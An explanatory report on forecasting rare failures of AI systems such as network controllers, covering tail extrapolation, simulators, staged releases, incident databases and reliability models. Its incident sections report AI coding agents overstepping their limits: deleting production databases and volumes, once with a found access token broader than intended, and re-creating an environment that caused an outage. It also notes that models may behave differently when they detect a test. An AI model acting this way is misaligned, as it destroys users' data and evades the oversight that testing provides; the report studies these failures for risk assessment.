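**Missing inputs** cause forecasting errors when a rare and dangerous kind of input appears in use but not in the test. Suppose one trouble report in 10,000 contains an old equipment code that the agent misreads. A test of 1,000 reports has a 90% chance of missing them all, but 100,000 reports in use would contain about ten. The line fitted to the test scores would describe only the other reports, so the forecast could be far too low even if those reports' scores followed the line perfectly.

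If common inputs carry no information about rare ones, no forecasting method can use them to predict failures on the rare ones. Engineers can test old equipment codes separately once they know that the codes cause trouble, but they cannot test inputs of a kind nobody has thought of.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Since better forecasting cannot remove this error, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test scores, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. After training, the forecast should also work on new sets of inputs.

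A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score. Another version, called minimal-change training, is designed to change the model as little as possible.

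They tested the main version in two artificial settings. In a password game, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so most tests of 44 prompts contained none, while most deployments of 891 prompts contained at least one. In the other setting, a simulated agent crossed a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts had many traps. All the results below come from passwords, layouts or prompts not used in training.

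| Setting | Cut in squared forecast error | Change in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Password game | About 60-fold | Highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude |
| Grid with traps | 14-fold | Worst shortfall from the best possible result fell to 1/3.5 |
| Harder password game, minimal change | 4.4-fold | Highest leak probability fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude |
| Toxic WildChat prompts, minimal change | 3.2-fold | Highest probability of an offensive first word fell by 1.7 orders of magnitude |

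Squaring the errors makes the improvements look larger than they are. A 60-fold cut in squared error is about an eightfold cut in the error itself, and a 14-fold cut is less than fourfold. In the password game, a typical forecast went from being off by a factor of more than 50 to a factor of about two.

Training for predictability had mixed results compared with ordinary safety training. In the password game, training the model directly not to leak the password reduced the squared forecast error less than sixfold, although it lowered the risk about as much as training for predictability did. On the grid, training the agent to perform better reduced the forecast error 15-fold, slightly more than training for predictability. When the researchers also corrected each forecast for its usual bias, training for predictability reduced the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for training the agent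 to perform better.

The largest improvement came with a fall of 40 orders of magnitude in the highest leak probability, and an accurate forecast of such a small risk has little practical value. The minimal-change results are smaller but more relevant to an operator that wants to know the risk of its existing system.

The first attempt on real prompts also went wrong. Training appeared to improve the forecasts greatly, but the models had become predictable because they had stopped working. When the researchers asked three of them ordinary questions, none gave a usable reply, and most of the replies consisted of asterisks. Ordinary safety training under the same conditions broke the models in the same way. Minimal-change training did not, and it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

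The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. They tested their models only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training. The method also requires someone to score a deployment-sized set of inputs, including rare kinds, during training. A vendor that already had such a set could use the method to make later forecasts from small tests more reliable, but an operator with a new system and unknown failure modes would not have one.

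### What a network controller would need

The forecast suits an agent built on a language model fairly well, because engineers could run each trouble report many times on test equipment and count how often the agent issues a forbidden command. Many radio controllers, however, always make the same change when given the same measurements. The failure probability for each input is therefore either 0 or 1, so a test without failures gives engineers no scores to extrapolate.

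To forecast failures that tests have not yet produced, an operator would need a continuous measure of how close each change came to causing one. One candidate is the load on the busiest neighbouring cell after the change, as a share of its capacity. Suppose one change in 100 pushes this load to 70% or more, and one in 1,000 pushes it to 76% or more. If each further tenfold increase in rarity adds six percentage points, the load reaches 100% once in 10 million changes. At 10,000 changes a day, the operator could expect an overload about every 1,000 days.

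This calculation doesn't need logarithms of probabilities, because load already has a clear failure point. It does assume that near misses and failures arise in the same way. A single command that shuts down a region violates that assumption, as it does for multilevel splitting. Suppose one change in 100 leaves 2% of a town's customers without a signal, and one in 1,000 leaves 4%. A straight-line extrapolation, in which each further 2% is ten times rarer, would put a complete blackout at one change in 10⁵¹. That estimate is far too low if a single bad command could cause one.

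No published study appears to have used this method to forecast an AI network controller's own mistakes. Schwarzer and Niekum believed that their grid experiment was the first use of the forecast outside language models. Network engineers apply extreme value theory to radio signals. *Extreme Value Theory-enhanced Radio Maps for Handovers in Ultra-reliable Communications* (2025) estimates the probability of an outage at each location from the lowest signal quality measured there. *Extreme Value Theory-based Distributed Interference Prediction for 6G Industrial Sub-networks* (2025) adds a model of extreme interference to a machine-learning predictor to capture rare peaks the predictor would miss. Both supply continuous measures that could be useful for a controller, but these describe the conditions it faces, not how often it makes a bad decision.

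In road safety, which is a closer parallel, researchers measure how near vehicles come to colliding, fit a model to the tail of those measurements, and extend it to the point of collision, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) checked such a model against near misses recorded by the sensors of Waymo's self-driving cars. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones, and some of the observed counts fell outside its 95% ranges. These errors matter because collisions lie even further out in the tail. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce the road testing needed for driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, and found none that could fully replace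 road testing.

A network operator could check its forecasts sooner than a carmaker can. The invented operator's engineers could fit a line to the loads after 1,000 changes, forecast the highest load over the next 90,000, and compare it with the result nine days later. They could repeat this for different regions and seasons, and drop the method wherever the forecasts were often too low. Good results would support using the line for overloads at about that scale, but not for failures a thousand times rarer or for blackouts that begin in other ways.

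## Simulated networks and staged release

The estimate of one town-wide blackout per million changes came from an invented simulator that made no errors in assessing changes. Real simulators make such errors, so operators gather more evidence before a new controller runs the whole network. They test it on a simulated network, run it beside the live system without letting it act, and then release it to a small share of the equipment. If measurements get worse, an automatic rollback restores the old version.

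### Simulators and digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular network. In *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks*, Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues (2024) require a twin to behave like the real network and accept the same commands. They wrote for a research group of the O-RAN Alliance, which sets specifications for radio networks, though the views are their own. Engineers can use a twin to run tests that would cause damage on the real network, such as cutting the power to half a city's cells. They can also compare two actions under identical conditions. *RAN-JEPA* (2026) uses a twin to compare putting a cell to sleep with leaving it on, because a live network can't do both with the same cell at the same moment.

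Simulators leave out some of what happens in real networks. *Cells on Autopilot* (2026) tests a program that steers phones between cells, in a simulator that uses cell positions from a Brazilian operator. The simulated radio waves travel in straight lines and lose at most 6 decibels (a factor of four in power) at each wall, whereas a real signal may reach a phone by bouncing off a building.

More elaborate models also make large errors. *A Foundation Model for Large-Scale Wireless Network Planning, Operation and Optimization* (2026) reports an average error of 5.71 decibels between its coverage predictions and field measurements, nearly a factor of four in signal power. Halving an antenna's power lowers the signal by only 3 decibels. Some of the error cancels when engineers compare predictions for the same street before and after a change, but the model could still miss a gap in coverage.

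A simulator also has to react to the controller. According to *CellTwin* (2026), earlier network emulators reproduce a fixed snapshot of one scenario. CellTwin instead learns from measurements how a live network's scheduler, the program that divides radio capacity among phones, responds to demand.

Alavirad and colleagues show how a gap in simulated data can go unnoticed. They examined a neural network that chooses the antenna beams connecting a roadside transmitter to a vehicle. One of the 61 possible pairs of beams was the right answer in more than half the cases, so a program that always chose it would have scored over 50%. The simulated vehicles were also nearly all along one diagonal of the map. The test data had the same gap, so a good score would not have shown whether the network worked in the other corners. When the team mirrored the scenes to put vehicles there, the network's confidence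 in its answers changed, which suggested that it had not learned to handle those areas.

Simulators may be better at comparing systems than at measuring failure rates. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compares attack detectors on a simulated industrial process and at a real plant. Detectors that did relatively well on one tended to do relatively well on the other, but their detection rates on the two did not match. The study covers only two processes, neither of them a communications network. If the pattern holds for networks, a simulator could help an operator choose between two controllers, but not estimate how often either would cause a town-wide outage.

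A simulator can reveal even very dangerous failures if they arise from mechanisms its builders included, but it cannot reveal an unmodelled fault in one vendor's radio software. Some machine-learning models also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Running in parallel without acting

In parallel running, or shadow deployment, the new program receives live measurements and records what it would have done, while the existing system stays in control. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual first step in deployment. The hypothetical operator would collect 10,000 proposed changes a day, including those for storms, without exposing any customer to them.

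Parallel running can reveal crashes, slow responses under real load, and absurd proposals in situations that the simulator left out. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured this benefit in an experiment with updates to robot-like agents. Parallel running caught an average of 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drifting behaviour per run that isolated tests had missed. The unstable retrying appeared only under live timing. Isolated tests were still needed, however, because they caught every case in which an agent had become worse at recovering from errors.

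Parallel running cannot show what a proposed change would have caused, because nobody makes the change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests estimating the difference:

added risk = predicted cost of the proposed action − predicted cost of the actual action

If a model predicts that customers would lose 40 minutes of service with the proposed antenna tilt and 30 with the current one, the added risk is 10 minutes. The prediction often comes from a digital twin, in which case the twin's errors also affect this estimate.

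*From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) gives an industrial example. A new program for routing requests among outside providers of a service ran beside the old one. In two incidents, the old program kept sending requests to a failing provider while the new one recommended another. This is good evidence that the new program detected the problem, but not that the other provider could have handled the extra load.

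Small errors can also accumulate once a program is in control. Suppose a faulty controller lowers a cell's power slightly every hour. In live use, this would create a gap in coverage by evening, but in parallel running each proposal starts from the old system's setting and so looks harmless. Parallel running is much more informative for a detector that only raises alarms, because its alarms do not change the traffic and the problem hardly arises.

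### Releasing to 1% of the equipment

A staged release, also called a canary release, lets the new program act on a small share of the equipment first. O2 and Nokia began with a single site, at Paddington in London, where they ran an AI radio feature while customers used the network (Daws, 2026, *O2 and Nokia deploy AI-RAN on live 5G network*).

If the invented operator releases its controller to 1% of its cells, the controller makes 100 changes a day. This cuts the expected number of failures per day a hundredfold, but evidence also accumulates a hundred times more slowly. A month without failures then supports an upper bound of only one failure in 1,000 changes, the same as for the storm changes, which also number 100 a day. Reaching 300,000 changes takes more than eight years.

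The risk per change is the same in a small release as in a full one. If the failure probability is one in 100,000, then 300,000 changes lead to three failures on average, whether they take a month or eight years. But a small release limits the damage before anyone reacts. Suppose a new version drops a cell in one of every 100 changes, and engineers need a day to notice the fault and remove the version. A full release would cause about 100 failures in that time, and a 1% release about one. If a fault shut down every cell under the program's control, the smaller release would cut off about 1% of customers instead of all of them.

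The table assumes the operator spends one week at each of four stages. It shows the failure probability that would have had a 95% chance of causing at least one failure by the end of each stage. The last column gives the chance that a town-wide blackout would have occurred by then if each change had a one-in-a-million probability of causing one.

| Share of cells | Changes so far | Failure probability with a 95% chance of showing up | Chance of having seen a town-wide blackout |
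|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 1 in 230 | 0.07% |
| 10% | 7,700 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 42,700 | 1 in 14,000 | 4% |
| 100% | 112,700 | 1 in 38,000 | 11% |

Before the program reached half the network, the release would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one change in 1,000. It would probably not reveal the town-wide blackout at all. Extending the 1% stage by a month would add only 3,000 changes, too few to help much with rare failures, but it would help with slow ones, such as a memory leak that takes three weeks to crash the program.

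If the operator installs the new controller in 1% of cells chosen at random, only about one in 10,000 pairs of neighbouring cells will have it in both cells. Evidence about harmful interactions between two such cells will then accumulate about 10,000 times more slowly than in a full release. A cluster of adjacent cells would include many such pairs, but would represent the terrain and weather of only one district.

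### Health checks and rollback

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta decides whether a release should continue. Every code or configuration change must pass through an automatic system of health checks. Many changes first run on test servers that receive copies of live traffic. They then go to a few machines or a small region, and spread in phases.

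At each phase, the system can compare measurements such as error rates and processor load on the changed machines with those on a matched control group of unchanged ones. Traffic rises and falls during the day, so a fixed limit might raise an alarm every evening, whereas the comparison accounts for the evening peak because it affects both groups. If a check fails, most of the release systems restore the previous version, and some pause and call an engineer.

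Small groups make these comparisons unreliable, so KL and colleagues let engineers skip some checks in the earliest phases. Suppose a new controller raises the share of dropped calls from 0.5% to 0.6%. The operator needs about 86,000 calls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this increase with a 5% significance test. If the controller runs on 1% of cells, and those cells handle 20,000 calls a day, collecting enough calls takes more than four days, and longer if dropped calls cluster in a few cells.

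At Meta, checks that often raised false alarms delayed releases, and engineers stopped investigating the alarms. The company began measuring the quality of each check and let engineers test a revised check on 30 days of past data before using it. In one year the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only 0.5% too low.

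This is a substantial improvement, but fewer false alarms do not by themselves make releases safer, since a check that never raises an alarm has no false positives. KL and colleagues recognise this and also estimate how many real problems each check catches, but they do not publish an overall figure for harmful changes that got through. They say the system prevents a significant number of serious incidents each year but do not give the number. An operator therefore cannot use their results to estimate how much such checks would reduce its own risk.

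Rollback limits how long a failure lasts, but it cannot reconnect an emergency call that has already dropped. It also needs a working connection to the equipment, which the faulty change may have cut. Restoring the old program does not automatically restore the antenna settings that the new one changed.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) warns that engineers may also need to restore the data processing that a model relies on. For example, suppose the old version took a cell's load as a percentage, and the data processing was changed to record it as a fraction for the new version. If engineers restored only the old model, it would read a full cell, recorded as 1, as 1% full.

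### What operators' field trials measured

Field trials show that some laboratory gains survive on live networks. In early 2026 the Japanese operator KDDI tried a program that reduces interference in signals from phones. According to Ericsson (2026), which makes the program, the trial covered about 1,500 cells on 5G and 1,300 on 4G. Pipeline reports that average throughput rose by 9.6% on 4G and 3.1% on 5G, although the program adjusted only the cells that carried most of the traffic. TelecomTV's *Ericsson and KDDI succeed in AI uplink optimisation field trial* reports that phones were sending 10% more traffic at the time, which makes the gains more impressive.

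T-Mobile's trial of a different program offers some evidence that results can carry over from a small release to a larger one. Ericsson (2026) reports that download speeds were up to 15% higher than with the older rule-based software, and that the large-scale results matched earlier tests in limited areas. But Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN gets real*, reports that the operator SK Telecom warned that extending such features across several vendors' equipment remains a challenge.

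These figures, like T-Mobile's for the January storm, measure benefits and not how often a change made matters worse. KDDI also tested a Samsung program on hundreds of cells around Tokyo, and peak-hour download speeds rose by 31% on average. But every figure the companies disclosed concerned download speed (RCR Wireless News, 2026). An average can also hide local harm. If 13 of 1,300 cells lost half their throughput and the others gained 10.2%, the average gain would still be 9.6%.

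### Attack detection in tests and in use

Researchers can run the same attack detector on recordings from several networks, so attack detection shows clearly how far test results can differ from performance in use. In 2010, the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators rarely used machine learning to detect attacks, despite years of promising research. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but a detector has to find new attacks in extremely varied traffic, where mistakes have serious consequences. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), they were mainly criticising the "closed-world assumption" that a benchmark represents everything a detector will meet.

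Twelve years later, Daniel Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes in using machine learning. Every paper had at least three. One of the mistakes is ignoring how rare attacks are.

The detector described earlier wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million harmless flows a day, which produces about 10,000 false alarms (a flow is one exchange of packets between two addresses). If the network also has 100 attacks a day and the detector catches 99% of them, it raises 99 true alerts, so only about one alert in 100 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert, checking a day's alerts would take about 840 hours. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 harmless flows.

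The same detector would look excellent in many tests. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) reports that one widely used dataset contains about one attack for every seven harmless flows. On that mix, more than 99% of the detector's alerts would be real attacks.

Campos also shows that how researchers split data into training and test sets can inflate results. One attack campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. If researchers split flows at random, the detector trains on some of these and is tested on others that are almost the same. With a random split of one dataset, the best detectors had an F1 score of 0.997, where 1 means they found every attack and raised no false alarms. When Campos kept whole campaigns out of the training data, the best score was 0.596, and that detector found only 47%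 of attack flows.

Shared campaigns probably explain only part of the fall. On a corrected version of the dataset, the best score under the stricter test was 0.949, so errors in the original data seem to have caused much of the fall. However, detectors trained on the original dataset found only 24% to 68% of attack flows in a similar dataset from the following year, even though its creators had used largely the same attack tools.

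To get more realistic traffic, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, recorded 10.3 billion events on a real organisation's network over 101 days and added simulated attacks. The five detectors they tested performed significantly worse on this data than on some public datasets and raised false alarms more often. Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, later used the same recording and three public datasets to test a deliberately simple detector. The table shows the share of malicious events that detector caught at two false-alarm rates.

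| Data | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted attacks in a laboratory | 94% | under 4% |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory's network, with attacks by a human test team | 62% | 34% |
| Real organisation's traffic, with simulated attacks | 9% | under 4% |
| Simulated company network | 0% | under 4% |

The detector in the base-rate example, which catches 99% of attacks with 0.1% false alarms, is therefore far better than this one on any of the four. More complex detectors did better on some of the data. Pikachu, one of these, was best at ranking malicious events above harmless ones in the real organisation's traffic. But it also flagged 6.6% of the harmless events, which would mean 660,000 false alarms a day on a network with 10 million daily flows.

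Pikachu's designers had also chosen its alarm threshold using the same data on which they reported its results. An operator can't do this, because the threshold must be set before the traffic arrives. When Zhao and Hassan set the threshold on earlier data instead, the share of attack campaigns that Pikachu detected at Los Alamos fell from 60% to zero.

Parallel running would let an operator measure a detector's false-alarm rate on its own traffic within days, by having analysts check a random sample of the alerts. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many real attacks the detector missed. The operator can add simulated attacks, as Wang and colleagues did, but the result depends on how closely the simulated attacks resemble those that real intruders will use.

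## Incident records, earlier versions and similar systems

Other companies' systems have failed in ways that the hypothetical operator's controller has not, and several organisations collect reports of such failures. The operator can also look at earlier versions of its vendor's controller and at similar controllers on other networks. These records contain more failures than one operator's first month of data, but the operator has to judge how much of this evidence applies to its own system.

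### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm involving AI and numbers each incident. Incident 1469, from late April 2026, involved an AI agent that deleted a company's data. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) used 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a similar collection. Of these, 346 came from the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 from the next 20 months, so the monthly average rose from about 19 to 84.

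That rise does not show that AI became more dangerous. Between the two periods, agents went from 1% to 18% of the new AI products in the same study, which suggests that people were using AI for riskier work and probably using it more. Journalists may also have become more interested. The number of incidents in a database is roughly

uses × failure probability × share of failures made public × share of those attributed to AI

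and the database supplies only the result. The security company Cyera, for example, counted 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, according to Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. If these came from a billion agent tasks and one damaging failure in 100 became public, the failure probability was about one in 53,000. If they came from 100 billion tasks and one failure in ten became public, it was about one in 53 million. Nobody knows either number well enough to choose between these.

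Some failures probably never reach an incident database that relies on the press. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on the help forum of Railway, which hosts other companies' software, the user johanstivenrengifo complained that an AI agent asked to look into a connection error had instead deleted a database and the disk that held it. The disk held about 400 megabytes of backups, a serious loss for one customer but unlikely to make the news.

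The cause of an incident can also be disputed. Part of Amazon's cloud service failed in December 2025. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) reports that the main outage lasted about 13 hours, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The story came from the *Financial Times*, whose sources said that the agent had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon blames "user error" in setting access permissions. It says that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that a second outage in the story never happened. Both explanations of the first outage could be true, since the agent could have chosen a bad action that a wrong permission allowed. Editors of incident databases could therefore disagree about whether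 to count it as an AI incident.

Telecom regulators have better records of outages, because the law requires operators to report large ones. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sorts these reports into system failures, human errors, malicious actions and natural phenomena. A blackout caused by a learned controller would normally count as a system failure, like one caused by broken hardware or an ordinary software bug. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) generally requires a report when an outage lasts at least 30 minutes and affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. The FCC keeps the reports confidential, and its cause codes separate software faults from hardware faults and procedural errors, but don't separate learned software from other software. The town-wide blackout in the worked example amounts to 600,000 customer-minutes, so the operator might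 not have to report it.

### Whether an assessor would have listed the failure

Even when an incident can't be used to estimate a failure rate, it can still test the sceptics' first premise, that nobody can list in advance how a learned system will fail. In two recent cases, the companies whose equipment was involved have given accounts of what happened.

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. Its machine-learning model uses a list of traits, called features, to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. According to Cloudflare (2025), a database query rebuilds the file of features every five minutes, and every machine on the network receives it. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's access permissions, and the query began to return duplicate entries. The software on the machines had room for 200 features and normally used about 60.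 When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software crashed, and visitors to the websites of Cloudflare's customers saw error pages. The outage was the company's worst since 2019, and restoring most traffic took about three hours.

The failure was in the software that fed the model, not in the model's predictions, so whether this was an "AI incident" again depends on the definition. Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero. Those who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away real visitors.

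A hazard and operability study would probably have found this failure mode, because applying its guide word "more" to the number of features would have led analysts to consider what happens above the limit of 200. Cloudflare's engineers had set that limit, but the program could not continue when a file exceeded it. The study would have been much less likely to identify a change of database permissions as the cause.

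The probability of the failure would also have been hard to estimate. Cloudflare makes a file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. A year without a bad file would support a 95% upper bound of one bad file in 35,000, or about three a year, and only if the database did not change.

Gradual release gave little protection because, although the engineers were updating the database a part at a time, each file went to the whole network within minutes. Good and bad files alternated at first because only part of the database had changed. The network kept recovering and failing again, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare has since begun checking its own files as strictly as files from users, adding ways to switch features off everywhere, and reviewing how each module of the traffic software handles errors.

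The second case, number 1469, involves PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the company's coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met an obstacle during a routine task in a test environment in late April 2026. The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway that turned out to hold the company's live data.

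Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine, which gave it access to the entire account. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly, the deletion took effect at once.

Secondhand records of the harm differ from Railway's account. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a report in the AI Incident Database, describes a 30-hour crisis and the deletion of all the volume's backups. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in OECD's incident monitor, adds "significant data loss". Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all the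 data and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway has an interest in saying so, but it was also in a position to know. An analyst who relied on the monitor to judge the severity of such failures would have recorded a permanent loss when there may have been a long interruption.

Railway could have listed this failure mode, because it had happened less than two weeks earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, a customer describes deleting the wrong volume with the same command on 13 April. The failure was harder for PocketOS to foresee, because the company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.

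Jackson and colleagues describe one way to look for such hazards, a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has the means to do, and the areas of life it could affect, instead of starting from known accidents. For the PocketOS agent, they would have had to ask what each password and token on the machine allowed. That could have revealed the danger without anyone predicting why an agent would delete a volume.

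In both cases an assessor had a fair chance of listing the harmful event and a poor chance of listing its cause. Listing the event is often enough to prevent harm, though not to estimate how often it will happen. Railway has now added a 48-hour delay to the direct command, which works whether the mistake comes from an agent or a tired engineer. The invented operator could likewise hold back any command that shuts down more than 100 cells, whatever issued it. Publicity alone does not stop such failures from recurring elsewhere. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

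### Matching past incidents to a new product

Thousands of incidents are on record, so a company first has to find those that could happen to it. RiskLens, which Tang and colleagues released in November 2026, takes a description of an AI product and ranks past incidents by relevance. The language model GPT-4o assigns every product and incident a value in each of eight categories, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A second model scores each incident by adding a learned weight for each category that matches the product's and another for similar wording. It then returns the five incidents with the highest scores.

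For a digital wallet, for example, the system chose a case in which chatbot users could see other people's private conversations. A simpler method that compared only wording chose a dispute about the images used to train a picture generator.

Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 products. GPT-4o picked the RiskLens choice in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%), and in 85% of comparisons for a sample of 150 later products. But RiskLens was trained on 50,000 relevance ratings from GPT-4o, so the test partly measures how well it reproduces GPT-4o's judgments. One researcher judged 50 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is reassuring, though someone outside the team would have been a better check.

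The RiskLens team also tested the system on 21 people with experience of AI, including graduate students and researchers. Each participant made a plan for assessing the risks of one product, explored the incidents that RiskLens suggested, and revised the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, which included completeness, rigour and confidence. One described the first attempt as "just like a gut feeling". But nobody else graded the plans, and there was no control group, so participants might have rated their revised plans just as highly if they had used a search engine instead.

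The team added 13 categories in response to their comments, including the failure mechanism and existing safeguards. The expanded system won 91% of comparisons with the wording-only method, up from 86%. The team had also changed the judging criteria, so the increase does not show that the new categories improved the choices.

RiskLens gives each risk an initial likelihood rating for the user to revise, but the rating is not based on a count of uses. An operator could use such a tool to add failure modes to its list. If the operator described an agent that changes network settings, the PocketOS case would be a useful result. The operator's engineers would still have to find out whether their own safeguards would have stopped the agent in that case, because a category for "safeguards present" is not enough to determine this.

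### Trends across earlier versions

The vendor of the invented controller retrains it every month, and each new version starts with no record of its own. Reliability-growth models use the record of the earlier versions. They assume that engineers respond to failures with fixes, and they fit a trend to the lengthening gaps between failures. In one of the oldest, the Duane model, the expected number of failures after *n* uses is

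*a* × *n*ᵇ

where *a* and *b* come from the data. If *b* is below 1, failures are becoming rarer, and the current failure rate is *b* times the average rate so far.

Suppose successive versions of the controller have dropped a cell a total of 100 times after 1 million changes, 200 times after 4 million and 300 times after 9 million. The number of failures grows with the square root of the number of changes, so *b* is 0.5. The average over the whole record is one failure in 30,000 changes, but the current rate under the model is one in 60,000.

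Zhao and colleagues tested models of this kind on Waymo's self-driving cars. Their data covered 51 months of road tests with 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over from the software. After each disengagement, they used every model to forecast the median distance to the next one. The forecasts differed, so the researchers checked each model's past forecasts against what had happened rather than picking a model in advance.

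If a model is well calibrated, half of the actual distances should be shorter than its forecast median, and a tenth should be shorter than its forecast 10% point. Most of the models failed this check and were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers then recalibrated them by using the errors in earlier forecasts to correct later ones. For example, if only 30% of past distances were shorter than a model's forecast median, they treated its next forecast median as the 30% point and moved the median further out.

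Recalibration removed much of the bias from most of the models and brought their forecasts closer together. But it made the Musa–Okumoto model, the best calibrated at the start, slightly too pessimistic. Four of the recalibrated models roughly agreed, and after the 400th disengagement they were more accurate than a fifth, more optimistic one. The best estimate at the end of the record was 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

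The test has two weaknesses. First, Waymo had reported monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month, though they repeated this to see whether it affected the results. Second, the test measures disengagements rather than accidents. Drivers who come to trust the software may take over less often when they should, so the trend could improve without the cars becoming safer.

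An operator could use the same procedure to plan for common failures, such as deciding how many engineers to have on call. But the operator could not use it to approve this month's version because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a growth model would not show a break in the trend until the next failure.

Some of Waymo's later fixes did not end the problems they were meant to solve. In late 2025, for example, it updated its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked and found that most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

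The second example involves freeway lanes closed for construction. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo's cars entered such lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November the company released an update to reduce the problem, and within days three more cars entered closed lanes. The rate was about one case every five days over the 37 days up to the update, and about one every four over the 13 days between the update and Waymo's recall of the software on 19 November. These numbers are too small to show that the update had no effect, but anyone who had assumed that it worked would have forecast fewer cases after it.

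### Pooling similar systems

Other operators' controllers are another source of data, and their records make up most of the evidence. Hierarchical Bayesian models can use these records without treating the networks as identical, because they estimate how much the systems differ. Nuclear engineers use such models to estimate the failure rate of a pump at one power station from data on pumps at many stations.

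Suppose five other operators have each made a million changes with similar controllers, and that these caused 1, 3, 4, 5 and 12 outages affecting more than 1,000 customers. The invented operator has made 300,000 changes with no such outage. A simplified calculation has four steps:

1. The average is 5 outages per million changes.
2. The variance of the five counts, a measure of how widely they are spread, is 17.5. If all five controllers had the same failure rate, chance alone would produce a variance of about 5, equal to the average. The other 12.5 reflects real differences between networks.
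3. A gamma distribution, a standard choice for uncertain rates, with an average of 5 and a variance of 12.5 carries the same weight as 5²/12.5 = 2 outages in 5/12.5 = 0.4 million changes. This is the prior.
4. Adding the operator's own record gives 2 outages in 0.7 million changes, or about 2.9 per million.

The 95% upper bound is about 6.8 outages per million changes. The operator's own month of data would give a looser bound, 10 per million, by the rule of three.

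The result depends on how similar the five networks are. In each row of the table, the other operators had 25 outages in total.

| Outages at the five other operators | What the spread suggests | Estimate for the invented operator, per million changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | No difference beyond chance | 4.7 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 12 | Moderate differences | 2.9 |
| 0, 0, 1, 4, 20 | Large differences | 1.0 |

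A month without outages hardly changes the risk estimate if other operators' controllers are all alike, because this operator's controller is probably like them. It is good evidence that this operator has one of the better controllers if the others differ widely.

Five networks are too few to measure such differences well, and a sixth with 30 outages would change every figure. A full hierarchical model therefore treats the average and the spread as uncertain too, and usually gives a wider range. It also assumes the operator knows of nothing that sets its own network apart from the others. That would be false if the five were all in mild climates, or if only operators with good results had agreed to share them.

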